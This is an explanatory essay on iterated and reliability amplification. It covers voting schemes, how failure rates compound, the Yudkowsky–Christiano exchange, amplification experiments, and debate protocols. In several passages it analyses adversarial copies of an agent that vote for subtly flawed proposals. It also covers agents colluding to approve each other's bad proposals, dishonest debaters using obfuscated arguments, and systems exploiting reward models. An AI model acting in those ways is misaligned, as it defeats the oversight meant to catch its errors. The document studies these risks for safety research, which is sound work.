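In amplification, errors can build up within one combined answer, as in a crowd workflow, and from one round of training to the next. Christiano described this problem in 2016 and proposed reliability amplification as a remedy. He considered such a step necessary if the system learns by imitating the combined answers.

### How failures multiply from round to round

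CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a system that behaves in an unintended way 1% of the time. If ten of its decisions go into one result, and any failure spoils it, the result fails 9.6% of the time. The product rule applies here too, but the system then trains on the results. If it learns to reproduce them faithfully, it starts the next round with a failure rate of 9.6% instead of 1%.

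When the failure rate is small, each such round multiplies it by about ten. A system that starts with one failure in a million decisions fails about 1% of the time after four rounds, 10% after five and 63% after six.

Christiano models an unreliable agent as one that behaves like a well-meaning agent with probability 1 − ε and like an adversary with probability ε. Such failures are worse than ordinary mistakes because an adversary would make the most damaging error available, while a careless crowd worker's errors fall more or less at random and may not matter. The designer therefore can't count on luck or on later repairs.

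### Three agents and a vote

In Christiano's scheme, three copies of the agent discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and a program picks at random among those with the most approvals.

If two or three of the agents are bad, the scheme fails, but this happens only about 3ε² of the time. Exactly one agent is bad about 3ε of the time, and picking a proposal at random would then choose the bad one in a third of those cases. The scheme would therefore fail about ε of the time, as often as a single agent. So it helps only if good agents can recognize good proposals better than chance.

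Suppose the two good agents always approve each other's proposals, each independently approves the bad one with probability a, and the bad agent approves only its own. The bad proposal wins outright if it fools both good agents, and wins a third of the time if it fools one and ties with the other two proposals. Its chance of winning is therefore a² + 2a(1 − a)/3. For small failure rates, this gives:

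| Chance that a good agent approves the bad proposal | Failure rate after the vote, relative to one agent | After combining ten sub-answers and voting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 12.5 |

Even if good agents are fooled only 10% of the time, the failure rate doubles every round. A single vote breaks even only if they are fooled no more than about 5% of the time. The designer could instead repeat the scheme with three groups of three. If the groups judge each other's proposals as well as single agents do, nine agents reduce failures to about 4% of the original rate, enough to offset the tenfold increase.

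### The failure rate at which a round starts to help

In the best case, the good agents are never fooled, and a vote of three fails only when at least two agents are bad. The vote then turns a failure rate of ε into about 3ε². If each answer depends on ten sub-answers, a round first raises the failure rate from ε to 10ε, and the vote turns that into 3(10ε)², or 300ε². This is lower than ε only if ε is below 1/300.

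The exact threshold is about 1 in 284, and small differences around it matter a great deal:

| Failure rate at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.00002% |
| 0.3% | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 0.4% | 0.45% | 0.57% | 0.89% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 13% | 86% |

This table is for a system that copies the voted answers perfectly, but Christiano notes that the human's reliability and the learning method both limit how low the failure rate can go. If training adds a failure rate of η in each round, a failure rate of ε becomes 300ε² + η in the next round. The rate can settle only if η is at most 1/1,200. For example, if training adds failures in 0.05% of answers, the rate settles at about 0.06%, provided it starts below about 0.27%. If training adds them in 0.1%, the rate rises every round, wherever it starts.

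Training by reward may tolerate the overseer's failures better than imitation does. Christiano observes that if the overseer fails 1% of the time, this changes the average reward for an action by only about 0.01, so the system should still avoid very harmful actions. But this assumes that training finds nearly the best behavior, and that the overseer doesn't fail much more often on some actions than on others.

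### When capability and reliability can rise together

Each round of amplification should make the system more capable but makes it less reliable, while voting does the reverse, because agents spend part of their time on discussion. Suppose one round of splitting adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, and one vote subtracts Δ from capability and divides the failure rate by R. Christiano's condition for progress on both is

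Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The logarithms appear because the effects of repeated votes multiply. Undoing the increase in failures from one round takes log R′/log R votes on average. Each vote lowers capability by Δ, and the total loss has to be less than the round's gain, Δ′. If a round multiplies failures by ten and a vote reduces them fivefold, the ratio is about 1.4, so a round has to add more than about 1.4 times as much capability as a vote removes.

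The condition is easier to meet if good agents are never fooled, because each vote is then more effective when the failure rate is lower. At failure rates below about one in 30,000, one vote can make up for two rounds of splitting. For any fixed number of rounds, a single vote is enough if the failure rate is low enough.

Christiano calls this the best case and expects that real agents will usually reduce failures only by a constant factor. He considers the condition plausible but far from certain. It is also hard to test, because there is no agreed unit of capability for measuring both Δ and Δ′.

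### Three differences from ordinary redundancy

CeSIA illustrates reliability amplification with an example in which three copies of a language model diagnose the same patient, and the diagnosis that at least two of them give is accepted. This is ordinary majority voting on short answers, but Christiano's proposal must handle decisions with many acceptable answers.

He gives an extreme example in which each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers can't recognize each other's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%.

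Reliability is harder to achieve over a sequence of decisions. Suppose three agents each have a good plan for securing a computer network. Choosing one agent's first action commits the group to that agent's plan. If that agent later fails, the others can't carry on because they don't know the rest of its plan. Christiano therefore wants the agents to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. In crowd work, a written outline can be that shared plan, though it rarely includes all of its author's reasons.

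The second difference is that the agents must have similar abilities. If the bad agent is much more capable than the good ones, it can win the discussion even when outnumbered. Even if it doesn't win, it may do harm by using its vote to choose between the two good agents' proposals. If it sees a subtle flaw that they have missed in one proposal, it can vote for that proposal. At least one of the three agents is bad in about 3ε of cases, so voting could raise the rate of subtle failures above that of a single agent.

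Agents also have less time to think about their own proposals. If discussion uses up a quarter of a working day, a decision takes three days of work instead of one, but each proposal gets only three-quarters of a day's thought. By contrast, the extra votes in a crowd workflow cost money but don't make the original worker's job harder.

### What votes cost in a deep tree

The cost of voting depends on whether voters share sub-answers. In *nested voting*, three voters each split the question independently and have their own helpers answer the parts, with voting on the helpers' answers too, down to the bottom of the tree. With votes at d levels, the bottom questions cost 3^d times as much as without voting. In *shared voting*, three agents answer each question using the same sub-answers, already chosen by vote, so the total cost only triples.

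The difference is large even for the earlier tree of 121 questions, with its four levels of three-way splits. If each answer has a 1% error rate when its sub-answers are right, and the final answer is right only if all the answers it uses are right, the results are:

| Method | Answers needed | Chance that the top answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| No voting | 121 | 30% |
| Shared voting, three votes | 363 | 96.5% |
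| Shared voting, seven votes | 847 | 99.996% |
| Nested voting, three votes | 22,143 | 99.96% |

If errors are independent, buying a few more votes on each shared question gives a better result than nested voting at about 4% of the cost.

But in shared voting, all the voters rely on the same split of the question. Suppose each of the 40 splits in the tree has a 1% chance of leaving out something essential, which makes the answer wrong. With shared voting, the chance that every split is sound is only 67%, and more votes on the answers can't raise it. With nested voting, the three voters use different splits, and the top answer is still right 99.8% of the time, as long as the splits don't all tend to leave out the same thing. Voting on the split itself would be cheaper, but crowds that tried this didn't reliably produce better splits.

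Iterated training also avoids the exponential growth in work, by teaching the system to answer the sub-questions directly so that a later round has to split a question only once. Voting then roughly triples the work at each round, as with shared voting. It also has the same weakness, because three copies of one trained system share whatever errors it has learned, including those from bad splits several rounds earlier.

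### Questions that every copy gets wrong

A reader of Christiano's proposal objected that it seemed to assume a small chance of failure on every input. If an agent usually fails on some question, voting over its answers makes failure more likely, as it does with crowd workers.

This can cancel the benefit of voting even if such questions are rare. Suppose the agent fails 90% of the time on 1% of questions and 0.1% of the time on the rest. Its average failure rate is 1%, and a vote of three reduces this only to 0.97%. Errors in ten such sub-answers would then spoil about 9% of results, and voting on those results wouldn't help where every voter faced the same questions.

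Christiano treats failures that workers share as a separate problem. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself working together. If each has an irresistible urge to do harm on one day in a million, a large group can easily overrule the affected copy. But a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work would persuade ten copies as well. He calls such an input an *attack*, and the task of making a group harder to attack than its members *security amplification*.

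He proposes defending against attacks by breaking questions into pieces too simple to contain one. He suggests testing this by searching through random simple questions for attacks. Ten people who each produced one question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and he thinks testing 100 million would be feasible with faster ways of producing them. He would feel fairly safe relying on 100 million questions not containing an attack, but unsafe relying on 10³⁰.

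However, a tree in which every question splits into ten has 100 million questions at its eighth level. If a test of 100 million random questions found no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as three per 100 million, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, the tree for a single answer would contain about three attacks at that level. The questions in a real tree wouldn't be random, and they might be safer or more dangerous than the ones tested.

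Splitting a task into simple pieces also loses information. Christiano acknowledges that no one translating a sentence would see all of it, so the translation would get worse, and the group might eventually have to rely on a dictionary. He accepts losing some abilities as long as the group can still learn and reason well enough to replace them, but it isn't yet known whether it can.

Direct evidence also shows that different models can share errors. Reward models, which score a system's outputs in training, have flaws that the system can learn to exploit. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested groups of reward models, including groups whose members had separate initial training. The groups did better than single models but could still be exploited, because all the members made similar errors on some outputs. The models were scoring outputs rather than voting on sub-answers, but the result suggests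 that separately trained copies shouldn't be treated as independent.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that even perfectly reliable agents might combine into something harmful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published his critique in 2018, with Christiano's replies inserted.

Yudkowsky compares amplification to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The room as a whole may understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. In the same way, many well-meaning agents could carry out a plan that none of them understands, and their good intentions would have no effect on it. Yudkowsky used the term "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for Christiano's description of people who work for a single day and pass messages to each other without anyone seeing the whole task.

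Christiano replied that he doesn't assume a group of well-meaning agents is automatically safe. In his view, harmful behavior comes from particular kinds of optimization, or searching for whatever scores best by some measure. He hopes to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization and combine them in ways that add capability without introducing any. He agreed that the method fails if well-meaning agents carry out such optimization without realizing it.

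Yudkowsky also named a task he thought the system couldn't do safely. He imagined agents that start the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and are then replaced. He asked how such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that requires calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. He suspected they could do it only by mechanically running a more intelligent program they didn't understand.

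Christiano answered that they should settle this by running the experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he proposed finding simpler tasks on which they disagreed. He expected the method could do things he thought were even harder than Yudkowsky's example. Yudkowsky hadn't said which other tasks would count, so success on one of them might not have changed his mind.

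Another exchange was about systems that don't imitate a person exactly. Yudkowsky thought exact imitation would remove many dangers but would require an AI so powerful that building it would already be dangerous. With inexact imitation, he saw no guarantee against hidden side effects. For example, an AI asked for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube could write one that works but also sends out phone signals. Testing whether the program solves the cube is much easier than testing whether it does nothing else.

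Christiano agreed that exact imitation isn't realistic. He hoped instead that a more capable overseer could examine the weaker system's reasoning, and that other methods could find situations where the weaker system was likely to behave badly. He wrote that if either this kind of oversight or reliability turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

Much of the critique doesn't depend on the value of ε, so it can't be answered by calculating how well voting works. Voting can reduce the chance that an agent departs from its assigned role, but it doesn't ensure that the roles add up to a safe plan. On this point, Yudkowsky's argument is stronger than Christiano's reply, because Christiano gave no general way to recognize a harmful combination. But Yudkowsky's examples don't show that useful work must be split so finely that nobody understands the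 result. For example, a person can understand a transit plan by combining summaries of its costs and risks, without having checked every bus route.

### Experiments on splitting and training

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested amplification on five artificial tasks. One was to apply a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items repeatedly and say where a given item ends up. Applying the shuffle twenty times is the same as applying it ten times and then ten more, so the question splits into two easier ones. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a chain of variable assignments.

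A hand-written program, instead of a person, split the questions into sub-questions. A second model learned to imitate that program, and the main system trained on the combined answers. At first, the main system answered sub-questions randomly, so it learned to answer only the questions that needed no sub-questions. As those answers became reliable, it could use them to learn slightly harder questions.

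The system learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with a system trained on correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question, but the program had to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, instead of tens of millions of correct answers.

Errors accumulated with depth. Christiano and colleagues report that combined answers at each level were slightly less accurate than the system's own answers at the level below, because each combined answer depended on several of those being right. The system's answers were in turn less accurate than the combined answers it was imitating. For the shuffling task, which has five levels of difficulty, adding a 1% error at each level would leave about 27% of answers wrong at the deepest level if nothing corrected the errors.

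Errors didn't come to dominate the method's answers, even though it had no general voting stage. One likely reason is that the system kept retraining on every level at once. As its answers to easy questions improved, so did the answers to harder questions that were built from them, and these replaced the earlier ones in the training data. Scattered errors in the training answers may also have little effect on a system that is learning a general rule. Neither the retraining nor the learning of a general rule would remove an error that the splitting program made consistently.

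For some tasks, the program also checked sub-answers. In the shortest-path task, it compared two candidates for the next point on the path and rejected any not directly linked to the starting point. When sub-answers were inconsistent, it could return a question mark instead of guessing. Real questions can seldom be checked this easily.

The 1/300 threshold applies to a particular design, in which each round permanently inherits the previous round's failures and only the vote repairs them. The experiment shows that continued training can handle ordinary mistakes better. It provides little evidence about rare deliberate failures, which the tasks didn't include, or about whether people can split useful questions. Christiano and colleagues say their results shed no light on the second point.

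Ought, a research organization, studied that question with people. In an experiment it published in 2020, participants judged short arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each person saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Some arguments for false claims failed because a step looked implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. The calculations for voting assume that most people would judge a step correctly, which this experiment suggests can be hard to achieve without context.

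The later puzzle experiments with MAKER and LEAD used much longer chains, but the models didn't have to find a way to split the task and didn't train on the combined answers. The experiments provide good evidence that redundancy can control random errors in a known procedure, but they didn't test whether errors build up over repeated rounds of training.

### Arguments whose faulty step nobody can find

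Debate is a related proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges the argument. The judge doesn't have to check everything, because each side can point to the weakest step in the other's case. An honest debater therefore needs to find only one error, while amplification needs most of the sub-answers to be right.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious difficulty with this, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can present a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks plausible. Neither debater can tell which step is wrong, so the honest one may know that the conclusion is false but have no particular step to attack.

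Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and nobody can tell which. If the honest debater picks one for the judge to examine, it has a 99% chance of being sound, so the dishonest debater will usually win.

The judge could reject every long argument with slightly uncertain steps, but that would also exclude many correct ones. More votes on each step don't help if the voters have the same evidence and all find the step plausible. Unlike the crowd errors that an auditor could find by comparing documents, the fault in such an argument may take more computation to find than either debater has.

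In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a response called *prover-estimator debate*. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover can then challenge one of these estimates, and the debate continues with that smaller claim until it reaches a claim a person can judge.

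The estimator no longer has to find the faulty step. In the example, it can answer 99% for every step, and the prover can't easily show that any particular estimate is wrong. But the estimates together don't support the conclusion, because they allow for one false step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The main assumption is *stability*, meaning that small changes in the estimates for the smaller claims don't greatly change the estimate for the conclusion. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be right isn't stable. If the steps are independent, lowering the estimate for each from 100% to 99% lowers the estimate for the conclusion from 100% to 37%. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the 100 claims to be right, the same change has almost no effect.

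The protocol therefore works for true claims that have a stable supporting argument, but some important claims may have only long, fragile ones. The result is also a theorem about ideal strategies, and no one has yet shown that training would produce debaters who follow them.

### What crowd research can and can't tell a designer

A designer of amplification can test each stage on correct input, as the crowd researchers did. On small questions with known answers, the designer can measure separately how often the person splits a question badly, how often the system answers a part wrongly, and how often the person combines correct parts into a wrong whole. Some of this is easier with models, because the designer can ask the same question hundreds of times and see whether the errors are scattered or always the same. But amplification is meant for questions that nobody can answer directly, and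 the measured rates may not hold for those.

The advice to spend more on early stages also applies to amplification. If the person splitting a question about network security forgets the routers, no copy will look at them. The omission may do more damage than in a crowd job, because the system can learn from the combined answer that routers don't need checking.

Methods for finding reliable workers are less useful for amplification. Giving more weight to better workers achieves little when all the voters are copies of one system. To get a similar benefit, a designer would have to vary the models, the information or the way the question is split, and then test whether the errors differ.

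Crowd workers may also cut corners because they earn a few cents per task. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a system are easier to coordinate because they are trained only to solve the problem they receive and have no conflicting interests. This depends on the training having worked. In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, Christiano considers agents that care only about collecting points and calls collusion a significant concern. Two agents that gain from each other's approval could approve each other's bad proposals, which would make a vote among three agents worse than no vote.

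The crowd results on cost are too pessimistic for amplification in one respect. A requester who pays for ten workers expects much more than one worker could deliver, but Christiano and colleagues point out that ten copies need to do only slightly better than one to provide a useful training signal. The system can then learn to produce the better answer by itself, so the ten copies don't have to run again every time someone asks the question. But a small gain in average quality doesn't guarantee fewer rare failures, so a designer has to measure the two separately.
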